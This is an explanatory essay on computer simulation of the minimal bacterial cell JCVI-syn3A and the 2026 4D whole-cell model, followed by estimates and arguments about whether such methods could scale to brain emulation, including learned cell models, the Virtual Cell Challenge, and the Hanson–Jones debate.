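By 2022 the group had a model of the whole cell. JCVI, the institute that made the organism, says that handling DNA, RNA and proteins alone involves about 2,000 reactions. The simulations suggested that the cell spends more energy on pumping substances across its membrane than on anything else, according to *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024). Quanta Magazine (2022) called the model the most complete computer simulation of a living cell so far. But the three-dimensional version covered only about 20 minutes of the cell's life, and the version that ran for a full cell cycle treated the cell as well mixed, which means it ignored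 where molecules were inside the cell.

### The 2026 simulation of a full life cycle

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, followed JCVI-syn3A through a complete cycle in space as well as time. They combined four methods, which Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* sets out:

| Method | What it calculates |
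|---|---|
| Rate equations | Breakdown of sugar; production of membrane lipids and DNA building blocks |
| Random events without positions | Transcription; supply of amino acids to the ribosomes |
| Random events on a three-dimensional grid | Movement of RNA and proteins; translation; breakdown of RNA |
| Brownian dynamics (a chain of beads jostled at random) | Motion, copying and looping of the chromosome |

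The grid matters because many molecules in a cell are scarce and must drift into one another before they can react. According to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, the model locates molecules to within 10 nanometres. A newborn cell, a sphere about 400 nanometres across, has room for about 33,500 10-nanometre cubes. The model represents the chromosome as a chain of about 54,000 beads, each standing for 10 base pairs.

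Simulating chromosome copying at first nearly doubled the run time (Yates, 2026, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). Andrew Maytin, a graduate student, solved this by giving the chromosome its own graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once, while a second GPU handled everything else. Simulating the 105-minute cell cycle then took six days, about 82 times longer than the cycle takes in a living cell. QCB (2026), the research centre behind the project, reports a range of four to six days and a total of 15,000 GPU-hours for 50 simulated cells.

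In a representative run, the cell starts copying its DNA at 5 minutes and finishes at 50. Its volume doubles by 65 minutes, but its surface area doesn't double until 105. Surface area takes longer because a sphere with twice the volume has only 1.6 times the surface, while two daughter cells need twice the surface of the original. So the cell keeps adding membrane after its volume has doubled, and stretches into a dumbbell shape as it does.

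No two of the 50 cells were alike, because many of the events are random. Proteins and RNA also divided between the daughters more or less by chance, with each molecule equally likely to end up in either one. A protein present in hundreds of copies is split nearly evenly, but with only ten copies, about one division in 500 leaves a daughter with none.

### How much of the result did the team put in?

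Zane Thornburg, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, told Yates that the simulated cycle's length was within two minutes of the real one's on average. How impressive this is depends on how much the team had already built into the model.

| Quantity | How the model gets it |
|---|---|
| Speed of DNA copying | Input: 100 base pairs a second, based on measurements in *Mycoplasma* |
| Many other reaction rates | Input, partly from other bacteria |
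| Membrane growth | Calculated, within limits set by fluorescence images of real cells |
| Separation of the two chromosomes | Imposed by an artificial force |
| Doubling time, lifetimes of messenger RNA, number of ribosomes | Calculated, then compared with measurements |
| Differences between daughter cells | Predicted |

The 45 minutes of DNA copying mostly follow from the first line. Two copying machines move in opposite directions around the ring, so each copies about 272,000 base pairs, which takes 45 minutes at 100 a second. The simulation adds only the finding that the cell's metabolism can supply building blocks fast enough to keep up.

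Another test compares the simulated and measured ratios of origins, where DNA copying starts, to termini, where it ends. Cells that are still copying have two origins but only one terminus, so a growing population has more origins than termini. DNA sequencing gave a ratio of about 1.2. The timings in the representative run give 1.28 if cells of every age are equally common, but a steadily growing population has more young cells than old ones. The standard formula accounts for this and gives about 1.35 from the same timings, which still roughly agrees with the measurement.

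The simulated protein numbers may also agree with measurements partly because the group's 2019 model used measured amounts of protein to guide how fast each gene produced it.

The doubling time is more persuasive, because it depends on sugar, lipids, proteins and membrane working together. But the test was not blind. AlphaFold's developers did not know the answers in the CASP contest, whereas the Illinois team already knew the doubling time was 105 minutes and, as Yates reports, repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. The doubling time is also weak evidence that the three-dimensional detail is right, because the earlier well-mixed model, which did not include positions, predicted 97 minutes, according to Plenty of Room, and so was only 8 per cent out.

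The remaining result, the differences between daughter cells, is a genuine prediction but is hard to check. *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* points out that several of the large datasets on this organism come from whole populations rather than single cells.

### What the model averages away or leaves out

At the density of water, the newborn cell would contain about 3 billion atoms, or roughly 100,000 in each cube of the grid. Thornburg and colleagues did not track each atom. Other researchers simulate biological material in nearly atom-by-atom detail, but *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* acknowledges that they can cover only short stretches of a cell's life.

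The model also lacks some larger structures. In real cells, several ribosomes often read the same messenger RNA at once, in clusters called polysomes. ScienceBlog reports that the model has no polysomes and makes slightly too little of some proteins, especially large ones. Maytin and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that 20 to 40 per cent of this cell's ribosomes could be in polysomes.

The largest known shortcut in the 2026 model is how it separates the two copies of the chromosome. Many bacteria have dedicated machinery for this, but JCVI-syn3A lacks the familiar systems, and nobody is sure how its chromosomes separate. The model pulled the copies apart with a force of about 12 piconewtons, roughly twice the pull of a single motor protein that carries cargo in animal cells. Maytin and colleagues describe the force as "fictitious" and have since tried to do without it.

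They simulated the chromosome alone, replaced the rest of the cell's chemistry with simple growth curves, and varied three properties of the SMC complexes: their number N, the speed v at which each one reels in DNA, and the time τ it stays attached. The outcome depended mainly on a combination they call loop coverage:

loop coverage = Nvτ / L

Here L is the length of the chromosome, so the result is roughly the fraction of the DNA that the complexes pull into loops. For example, 50 complexes that each pull in 200 base pairs a second for 75 seconds give 50 × 200 × 75 / 543,379, or about 1.4. The chromosomes generally separated without help when loop coverage was above 1. The two exceptions among the 27 combinations were one that succeeded at 0.92 and one that failed at 1.29.

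So the artificial force may be unnecessary. But the new simulation needed a different fix, because the SMC complexes squeezed the DNA into a tighter clump than microscopes show in real cells. The team repeatedly made the simulated DNA three times as thick, so that it pushed itself apart, and then let it settle at its normal thickness. They suspect that they either lacked the computing power to simulate enough random motion or left out some physics, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands.

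The simulated ribosomes are also in the wrong place. In electron-microscope images they are scattered evenly through the DNA, but in the chromosome model they drift towards the edge of the cell, and Maytin and colleagues saw the same thing in the full 2026 simulation. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* criticises some earlier models of this cell for building in the correct layout from the start. Their builders placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and then threaded the DNA through the remaining space, so the DNA was bound to fill the cell. The paper argues that the cell's unusually large share of positively charged proteins, which those models left out, may help explain the real layout.

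### Can cells be modelled after all?

At least one living cell, JCVI-syn3A, is simple enough to simulate. Thornburg and colleagues left out the positions of billions of atoms, and their simulated cell still grows and divides at about the right speed. It was not obvious beforehand that averages would work for a cell as they do for the atmosphere, but this result shows that they are good enough for simulating this cell's growth and division.

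Lee's worry about missing specifications still applies. The builders had no list showing that polysomes or electrical charge would matter. They compared the simulated cell with a real one and used the mismatches to decide where to look. This is slower than reading a specification, but it works as long as someone measures the right thing.

A cell model that does well in normal conditions may still fail in abnormal ones. A harder test is to predict how fast a cell will grow after a gene is deleted or its food supply changes, before anyone measures it. Plenty of Room lists working under different conditions as one of three requirements for a virtual cell, and says we are "not even close" to having one. The measurements that Thornburg and colleagues list in support of their model all describe the ordinary cell cycle.

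The model would almost certainly fail some of these tests. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the group's earlier modelling identified 30 essential genes whose function was unknown. (Biologists have since used computational methods to propose functions for all 452 proteins.) If modellers don't know what a protein does, they can include the resources used to make it but can't simulate its function. Deleting its gene would kill a real cell, but in the simulation it would only save a little energy.

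*The matter/life nexus in biological cells* (2024), from another group building its own model of JCVI-syn3A, makes a different criticism of whole-cell models, that their completeness "provides too much information". The group wants to know what makes matter alive, and a simulation with thousands of reactions can be nearly as hard to interpret as the cell itself. This matters a lot to a biologist looking for principles, but less to someone who only wants a working copy, since Hanson's case for brain emulation never required anyone to understand the brain as a whole.

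But JCVI-syn3A is among the easiest cells to simulate. It has no nucleus, fewer than 500 genes and very little of the machinery that other cells use to switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings. Neurons depend heavily on this machinery, for example to strengthen a synapse for the long term, but a model of the minimal cell includes hardly any of it.

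## Could cell simulation be scaled up to a human brain?

The computing power needed to simulate the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A is a sensible starting point for estimating what a brain simulation would need, although a neuron is far more complicated. Simulating a brain at that level of detail is far beyond any hardware now in prospect. Even with unlimited hardware, modellers would not know most of the numbers such a simulation needs.

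### How many chips would it take?

The following estimate is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a published forecast. A newborn JCVI-syn3A cell has a radius of about 0.2 micrometres, which gives it a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres. A human brain of 1.2 litres has a volume of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, as much as 3.6 × 10¹⁶ minimal cells. Thornburg and colleagues used two GPUs per cell, and their simulation ran 82 times slower than life. To run a brain's volume of such cells in real time would therefore take

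3.6 × 10¹⁶ × 2 × 82 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ GPUs

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were running. If each GPU in the cell simulation counts as one H100, simulating a brain in real time would take about 370 billion times as many as were running. At the cell simulation's speed, 82 times slower than life, it would still take more than four billion times as many.

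*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which relays Epoch's figures, gives a growth rate for the world's AI computing capacity of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate the gap would close in about 22 years. But an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 6 × 10¹⁸ needed would, at full power, use more than 20,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from chips that do more work per watt rather than from more chips, and efficiency has improved much more slowly than total capacity. If computing power doubled every two years instead, closing the gap would take about 77 years.

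The estimate rests on several assumptions, and they err in different directions.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue holds as much DNA per unit of volume as the minimal cell | Too high, by at most a factor of two | One of the two GPUs handled only the chromosome |
| Each cell keeps its newborn volume | Too high, by less than a factor of two | The simulated cell doubles in volume before it divides |
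| Each cell cycle takes six days to simulate | Too high, by up to a half | QCB gives a range of four to six days |
| Brain tissue has chemistry as simple as the minimal cell's | Too low, perhaps by a lot | A neuron has thousands of kinds of protein, the minimal cell 452 |
| Joining the pieces costs nothing | Too low | Neighbouring GPUs would have to exchange molecules and signals constantly |
| Modellers keep using the same methods | Too high, perhaps enormously | Better programs or a coarser model could cut the cost |

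The first row needs explaining because the brain has only one eighteenth as much DNA as 3.6 × 10¹⁶ minimal cells would. It has roughly 170 billion cells, including non-neuronal ones, each with about 6.4 billion base pairs. Mature neurons also don't copy their DNA. Even so, leaving out DNA altogether would only halve the number of GPUs.

A factor of two hardly matters when the shortfall is a factor of 370 billion. The last assumption matters much more, because a model that represents only neurons' signals, and not their chemistry, would need many orders of magnitude less computation.

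### Published limits on molecular simulation

The physical scientists Netz and Eaton published a more formal version of this argument in *Estimating computational limits on theoretical descriptions of biological cells* (2021). They derived approximate equations for the computing time needed by two methods: molecular dynamics, which follows the movement of every atom, and a method that solves equations for the rates at which molecules react. They concluded that the second method might soon be able to describe the genetically simplest bacterium, and five years later Thornburg and colleagues came close to doing that with a mixture of methods. Netz and Eaton expected neither method to work for a human brain for many decades, and thought it might never be possible, even with quantum computers.

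Gupta, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The ugly, bad, and good stories of large-scale biomolecular simulations*, give a formula for the atom-by-atom method:

computing time ≈ a × N ln N × T / (Δ × n)

Here N is the number of atoms and T is the length of the event in real life. The computer advances the simulation in steps of length Δ, about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because atoms vibrate so quickly that longer steps would give wrong results. The computer performs n operations a second, and a is a constant of about 100,000. Gupta and colleagues set n at 10¹⁷, the speed of a large supercomputer. Putting in figures for three systems gives these results:

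| System | Atoms | Time simulated | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large group of molecules | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond | 160 days |
| A minimal cell | 3 × 10⁹ | 105 minutes | 13 billion years |
| A human brain | 10²⁶ | 1 second | 2 × 10²³ years |

(Gupta and colleagues give rounder figures of about a billion years for a simple bacterium and up to 10²³ years for a brain.)

The formula assumes that computing power does not grow and that scaling is perfect, meaning that a machine with twice as many processors finishes in half the time. Real machines rarely achieve this. Estimating a date also requires a growth rate. Simulating the brain's atoms in real time would require a computer about 6 × 10³⁰ times faster, which would take roughly 200 years to reach if speed doubled every two years.

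rbharath starts from similar numbers and arrives at "at least 100 years". In the essay's account, the reach of molecular simulation grew ten-trillion-fold in fifty years, through better algorithms as well as faster chips, and a brain needs about 30 more orders of magnitude. At the historical pace that would take about 115 years. Nobody can know whether either growth rate will last for a century, so the dates mean little beyond "not soon".

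These limits also don't rule out brain emulation in general. They apply to a model near the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, and Gupta and colleagues themselves question the value of simulations in which most of the atoms are water. Coarse-grained models, which treat a cluster of atoms as one bead, need 100 to 1,000 times less computation. That helps greatly in studying a virus, but for a brain it removes only two or three of the 30 missing orders of magnitude.

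*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* makes the much more optimistic estimate that people may be able to emulate a brain around 2040. It reaches this date by treating the proteins and ribosomes in a brain cell as computing units, then multiplying their number by their operations per second and by the number of cells.

The paper allows about 10 million proteins per brain cell, which looks low. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of JCVI-syn3A, built from measured concentrations, that packs 7,193 proteins into a ball 200 nanometres across. The brain has about 7,000 cubic micrometres of volume for each of its cells. At the same density, that volume would hold about 12 billion proteins, over a thousand times the 10 million allowed. The larger weakness is that matching the number of operations per second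 in a brain would not produce a model of it, since a modeller would still have to know what each molecule does.

### Too many unknowns, too few measurements

To simulate a neuron as Thornburg and colleagues simulated their bacterium, a modeller would need to know how much of each protein the neuron contains, where each protein is, and how fast each of its reactions runs. Biologists can identify many cell components, but according to the American Physical Society, their amounts and reaction rates are often unknown. Westerhoff et al. (2003), in *Attractive Models*, wanted to build cell models entirely from measured rates but found very few processes for which biologists had measured every rate.

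Bray (2015) argued in *Limits of computational biology* that biologists were still a long way from completely describing how *E. coli* swims towards food, even though this is one of the best-understood behaviours of any cell. They particularly lacked the molecular details that fine-tune the behaviour and adapt it to different conditions. A neuron also depends on fine-tuning, since its synapses change with use.

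It may seem that a modeller could choose values for the unknown rates by adjusting them until the model behaves like a real cell. The trouble is that many different sets of values can pass this test. Suppose a biologist measures a steady 1,000 copies of some protein at a synapse. In a simple model, the steady amount is the number of copies made per minute divided by the fraction that breaks down per minute:

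10 / 0.01 = 1,000
100 / 0.10 = 1,000

Both versions fit the measurement perfectly, as does any other pair of rates with the same ratio. But if the cell stops making the protein, the first version has 819 copies left after 20 minutes and the second has 135. If this protein keeps the synapse strong, the two versions give different predictions of how long a memory lasts.

A second measurement, of how fast the amount falls, would settle the question. As a rule, a model needs at least one independent measurement for each unknown number, and the number of unknowns rises quickly with the number of kinds of protein. The minimal cell's 452 kinds can form about 100,000 pairs, and a cell with 10,000 kinds has about 50 million possible pairs. Most pairs don't react, but researchers have to find out which ones do, and each of those adds at least two unknown rates, one for binding and one for separating.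 Many of these values may also depend on where in the neuron the proteins are. *Minding the gap* reports about 1,000 proteins on the receiving side of a single synapse, and their average amounts across the neuron would not show how any one synapse differs from its neighbours.

Gupta and colleagues expect atom-level models of cells to suffer from overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to scarce data. They add that two errors may cancel out, so that a model matches an experiment for the wrong reasons. The standard safeguard is to fit the model to some of the data and test it on the rest, but this requires plenty of data. A faster computer can search through more sets of parameter values, but it can't determine which set is right when several fit the data equally well.

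However, a modeller may not need every number. In the chromosome simulations of Maytin and colleagues, whether the two copies separated depended mainly on loop coverage, which is one combination of the SMC complexes' properties. A modeller could get each property wrong and still get the right result, as long as the combination was about right. If a neuron's signals also depend on a few such combinations, the number of unknowns that matter could be much smaller. But someone would have to discover those combinations by testing neurons under many conditions.

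### Learned cell models as a shortcut

Several groups hope that models trained on data can predict how cells behave without needing reaction rates, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures.

Much of the data comes from a method called Perturb-seq. Researchers alter the activity of one gene in each of many cells, often with CRISPRi, a technique that blocks the gene's transcription. They then count the messenger RNA from every gene in each cell, which shows how active the genes were. Counting destroys the cell, so researchers can't follow one cell over time and must compare treated cells with untreated ones. *CellChain* (2026) lists genome-scale Perturb-seq among the resources that modellers build on, along with Tahoe-100M, a large collection of experiments testing drugs on cells. A typical model takes the counts from untreated cells and the name of a gene, and predicts the counts that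 researchers would find after altering that gene.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) compared several of these neural networks with simple methods and found that none of the networks did better (discussed in *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* by Valence Labs, an AI drug-discovery group). One of the simple methods predicts the effect of altering two genes at once by combining the effects of altering each alone. If one alteration raises the activity of a third gene by 20 per cent and the other raises it by 10 per cent, the method predicts a rise of 32 per cent (1.2 × 1.1). It ignores any interaction between the two genes. If a network can't beat this method, the comparison provides no evidence that the network predicts interactions usefully, which is the main reason for wanting a complicated model.

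Some modellers replied that the tests were at fault. For example, if blocking a gene changes the activity of 100 genes out of 10,000, a program that always predicts "no change" will be correct for 99 per cent of the genes but useless to a biologist. A 2025 paper cited in *AmbiModBench* (2026) argues that deep networks do beat uninformative baselines if the metrics are well calibrated. The title of another paper, *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026), states the opposing view.

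Both sides may be right about different tests. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple models can match or beat complicated ones in some settings, while deep networks can do better on metrics designed around the specific effect of each gene. It adds that a simple linear model may capture the overall trend in gene activity and still make large errors about which genes an alteration affects. AmbiModBench addresses the related problem that many alterations cause some of the same changes. For instance, blocking any of several essential genes may put a cell under stress and switch on the same stress genes. A model could learn this common response and score well without learning what any particular gene does.

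### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up an annual contest to test these models on unseen experiments. For the first contest, in 2025, it blocked 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Contestants received some of the results to train on and had to predict the rest.

Arc scored the predictions in three ways. One score measured whether a model identified the right set of affected genes. Another measured whether the predicted effect of blocking a gene was closer to the true effect of blocking that gene than to the effects of blocking others. The third was the average error across all genes, and almost every model did worse on it than a baseline that predicted the average cell. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* attributes some of this to noise in the measurements and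 concludes that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all the metrics.

The contest also showed how easily a score can mislead. The scoring didn't penalize teams for doing worse than the baseline on average error, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. One team then showed that scaling up all the predicted effects could improve the second score without any new knowledge of biology. Arc replied that teams still needed real biological signals to reach the top. The winners, from the company BioMap, had found that neural networks alone did not reliably beat statistical methods, so they gave their network simple statistics as extra inputs, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments.

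Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder contest than before, with six human cell lines, three for practice and three for the final ranking. Contestants saw only untreated cells from each line and had to predict the effects of blocking a list of genes. They could train on any other data, and Arc ranked them on a combination of six metrics.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the DNA-sequencing company Illumina won the contest with a score of 0.4399, and that the top seven teams all used real experiments. The score combines several metrics, so it doesn't mean that 44 per cent of the predictions were correct. Illumina (2026) calls its predictions "highly accurate" and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a growing collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. But first place shows only that Illumina did better than the other contestants,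 and the company has a commercial interest in the atlas. Still, the contest was a more useful test than the one Arc set in 2025, because contestants had to predict responses in cell lines they had never seen altered.

More data may well improve these models. The research organisation Biohub (2026) said in April that an accurate predictive model of the cell would need orders of magnitude more data than anyone has, and committed $500 million over five years. By October, Biohub and its partners, including the US Department of Energy and Google DeepMind, had raised the total to $1.8 billion in funding, data and computing, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). The effort is partly meant to give cell models an equivalent of the measured protein structures AlphaFold learned from.

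### Predicting gene activity is not modelling a neuron's signals

A model that perfectly predicted every messenger RNA count in a neuron would still not simulate the neuron's firing. Each spike depends on ion channels that are already in the membrane, and a neuron can fire thousands of times in the minutes or hours that messenger RNA levels usually take to change. The counts also do not include the neuron's voltage, and they are only a rough guide to how much of each protein it contains.

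The counts also leave out most of the changes that learning makes to a neuron. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so one count per gene gives about 20,000 numbers per neuron, fewer than the 30,000 synapse strengths of a large cortical neuron. Two neurons could have identical counts and still respond differently to the same input, because different synapses are strong in each.

Another complaint from biologists, made in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, is that learned models can predict gene activity and responses to alterations, but biologists still lack a basic account of how molecules together produce a cell's identity and function. Hanson's kind of emulation could work without such an account, but its builders would have to train any learned model on electrical recordings from neurons, with incoming signals as the input and the neuron's voltage or spikes as the output.

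A model of gene activity might still be useful for the slower changes. When a neuron strengthens a synapse for the long term, it switches on genes and makes new proteins. An electrical model fitted to a few minutes of recording would miss this. A learned cell model trained on neurons could perhaps predict which genes respond. Researchers would then have to work out how the new proteins change each synapse, because counts of messenger RNA do not show this.

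## How much of a cell must a copy of the brain reproduce?

Besides passing on signals, a neuron burns sugar, makes proteins and repairs its membrane. If a working copy of the brain had to include all of this, the missing reaction rates and the amount of computing required would make emulation infeasible. Hanson thinks a copy can leave out almost everything except the signals. The physicist Richard Jones thinks nobody can separate the signals from the molecules that carry them. Evidence from neuroscience partly supports each of them, and suggests that how much a copy must include depends on how long it has to keep working.

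### Hanson's decoupling argument

In 2011, Hanson responded to Lee's complaint that a brain has no specification. He argued that a signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. A hearing aid, for example, has to make quiet sounds louder. It also has countless physical properties that have nothing to do with sound, such as the temperature of its battery and the position of each atom in its case. If those properties affected the sound, the hearing aid would work badly, so its designers have to shield the signal from them. Hanson thinks natural selection favoured brains that shield their signals in the same way. He concludes that a modeller needs to find only the signal variables and how each part of the brain turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

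Sandberg and Bostrom's notation makes the claim more exact. Let x be the brain's complete physical state, and split it into s, the signal variables, and r, everything else. Decoupling means that the next value of s depends on the inputs I and on s, and hardly at all on r:

s(t+1) ≈ h(I, s(t))

A modeller who knows the rule h can ignore r. Hanson allows for an exception because some signal processors use random noise, which may come from almost any physical source. He also admits that nobody knows how many variables s contains and that a brain with more of them would be harder to emulate.

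Hanson's main evidence is the artificial ear, which 200,000 people had at the time. It does not simulate the physics of a real ear, but its users can do most of what hearing people do. He adds that people still function, though not exactly as before, after a knock on the head or on drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He wants emulations that can do people's jobs, and he thinks the equivalent of a person on mild drugs would be good enough.

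Lee replied that the artificial ear was a poor example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. They worked out what an ear does and built a different device to do the same job, rather than scanning an ear and copying it. Nobody understands what the brain does in that much detail. Lee also thought Hanson had changed his position, from copying a brain without understanding it to working out its important signals first. Hanson answered that modellers need to understand only the cell types.

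That answer is consistent, but the artificial ear does not support it, because nobody built one by modelling the ear's cell types. The device also sends its unfamiliar signal to a living brain, which can learn to interpret it over months. An emulation would have no healthy tissue to adjust to errors, because every part would be an approximation.

The evidence from drugs and knocks to the head is better, though it also counts against a simple version of the argument. A knock on the head disturbs a huge number of molecules but often does little harm, while a small dose of anaesthetic makes a person unconscious. Brains seem to be well protected from some physical disturbances and very sensitive to particular chemicals. Hanson can reply that those chemicals belong in s, but s would then include a good deal of chemistry.

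### Jones's molecular objection

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones points out that engineers can predict the outputs of a mobile phone's processor without simulating its atoms, because its designers gave the circuit elements sharp thresholds. He calls this scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom also described in computers, a "digital abstraction layer". He sees no reason to expect one in a brain, because nobody designed it to have one. Signals in a brain also alter the hardware, since synapses change with use.

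Jones then argues that molecules do the brain's computing. An ion channel is a protein that changes shape when the voltage around it changes. A receptor changes shape when a neurotransmitter binds to it, and long chains of such changes strengthen or weaken a synapse. The biologist Dennis Bray pointed out in 1995 that a single protein can act as a logic gate. An enzyme that works only when two other molecules are attached to it, for example, computes "A and B". An amoeba navigates using circuits like these. Jones thinks neurons inherited the same machinery and added electrical signalling, so a true simulation of a brain would have to represent molecules. In *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer*, Jones (2016) writes that emulation is possible only if someone can abstract the brain's logic from its molecular detail.

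Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that evolution does use modules and abstraction. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of muscle that does many jobs, and one main fast signalling system. He argued that signals that alter the hardware have a parallel in engineering, where chips already exist whose circuits can change while they run. Bones and lungs are also made of molecules, but doctors replace some body parts without modelling their molecules. Randomness is easy to imitate, and most people who expect emulation to work already assume that the scan will record chemistry as well as shape.

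The point about bones and lungs shows that Jones's conclusion doesn't follow just from what brains are made of. But it has the same problem as the artificial ear example, because surgeons know what a hip joint is for. The reprogrammable chips show only that signals can rewire hardware that has a clean digital layer, and Jones doubts that brains have one.

A modeller can sometimes ignore individual molecules. Ion channels open and close at random, but a neuron's voltage depends on how many are open. Suppose each channel is open half the time. Of 10,000 channels, about 5,000 will be open at any moment, give or take 50, or 1 per cent. Of 20 receptors at a small synapse, about 10 will be open, give or take 2.2, or 22 per cent. Randomness therefore matters at the synapse, but a program can draw a random number for how many receptors are open without tracking where each one is, much as Thornburg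 and colleagues simulated transcription without positions. Even if the molecules do the computing, as Jones says, a model might need only a few numbers to describe their combined effect.

The disagreement is partly about the goal. Jones defines uploading as a simulation that accurately predicts what a particular person will do and convinces observers that it has captured that person's identity. Hanson wants a competent worker, a standard that a model could meet while failing Jones's.

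### Chemistry that a wiring map leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a connectome would probably not be enough to reproduce a mind. A standard connectome leaves out neuromodulators, hormones such as testosterone, and even the direct electrical connections between some neurons. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring.

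Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two positions. One is "subneural functionalism", the view that the mind depends on what the brain's parts do, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. If so, an emulation needs more data than its supporters hope, and he considers it unworkable if it needs every molecule. The other is the biological theory of consciousness, on which only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. He claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out. If it is true, an emulation would feel nothing, and he suspects it might then do nothing either, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way.

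The first position is a problem for the view that a wiring map is enough. Hanson doesn't hold that view, and level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder already includes neurotransmitter concentrations. How far below the neuron the important parts lie also matters a great deal. Recording one dopamine level for each small region of the brain would add little to the size of a model, but tracking every dopamine molecule would make the model impossible to run.

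It is less convincing to argue that a model that feels nothing would also do nothing. If a model reproduces the signals that a brain sends to its muscles, it will produce the same actions whether or not it feels anything. If it doesn't reproduce them, the modellers have left out something that affects the signals, and experiments can in principle find it. The biological theory might still matter a great deal to someone who hopes to live on as an upload.

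### Two equations for a neuron

The simplest widely used model of a neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which goes back to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. It describes the whole cell with one changing number, the voltage V across its membrane, measured from the resting level:

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here I is the current flowing in from synapses and R is the membrane's electrical resistance. Their product RI, the drive, is the voltage the neuron would eventually reach if it never fired. The term −V is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly all this happens. When V reaches a threshold θ, the model records a spike and resets V to zero. With a steady drive above the threshold, the time between spikes is

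T = τ ln(RI / (RI − θ))

If a neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a threshold of 15 millivolts and a drive of 20 millivolts, the time between spikes, T, is 20 × ln(20/5), or 27.7 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second. If a modeller underestimates the drive by 10 per cent, at 18 millivolts, T becomes 20 × ln(18/3), or 35.8 milliseconds. The model then fires about 28 times a second, so a 10 per cent error in one parameter cuts the firing rate by over a fifth.

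The error grows because the neuron is close to its threshold. At a drive of 60 millivolts, the same 10 per cent mistake would lower the firing rate by only about 12 per cent, while at 16 millivolts it would stop the neuron from firing. So Lee's worry about small inaccuracies in neuron models is reasonable, at least for neurons near their threshold.

But errors can also cancel. The formula depends on the drive and the threshold only through their ratio, so a model with the wrong drive (18 millivolts) and the wrong threshold (13.5 millivolts) still fires at the original 36 times a second.

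Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more detailed model in 1952, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. It calculates the spike itself from the flow of ions:

C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The three subtracted terms are the currents carried by sodium ions, by potassium ions and by a general leak. Each g is the greatest conductance that current can have, meaning how easily the ions flow when every channel is open. Each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the gates in the channels are open. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, for instance, then m³h is 0.075, and sodium flows as if 7.5 per cent of its channels were open. Each gate variable follows an equation of its own,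 such as

dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, the m gates open quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further and produces the spike. The h gates then close and the n gates open, more slowly, so that potassium flows out and the voltage falls again.

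These equations are good evidence for Hanson's view. The proteins that Jones describes appear in the model only as three averages, m, h and n. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced the spike without knowing the structure of an ion channel, which biologists worked out only decades later. But the equations do not describe how their own parameters change over time, which is part of Jones's complaint about such models. For example, nothing in them would change gNa if the cell made more sodium channels.

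### Replacing a detailed neuron with a neural network

To model a neuron realistically, modellers divide it into many small compartments, each with equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, and connect them in the shape of the real cell. The resulting model can have thousands of equations. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020 preprint, published 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested whether an artificial neural network could learn to simulate a neuron without such equations.

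"Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" began with an integrate-and-fire neuron that received input from 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit learned to copy it well, using the last 80 milliseconds of input. Copying a detailed model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. This larger network estimated the probability of a spike in each millisecond. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one with the spike 99.1 per cent of the time. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

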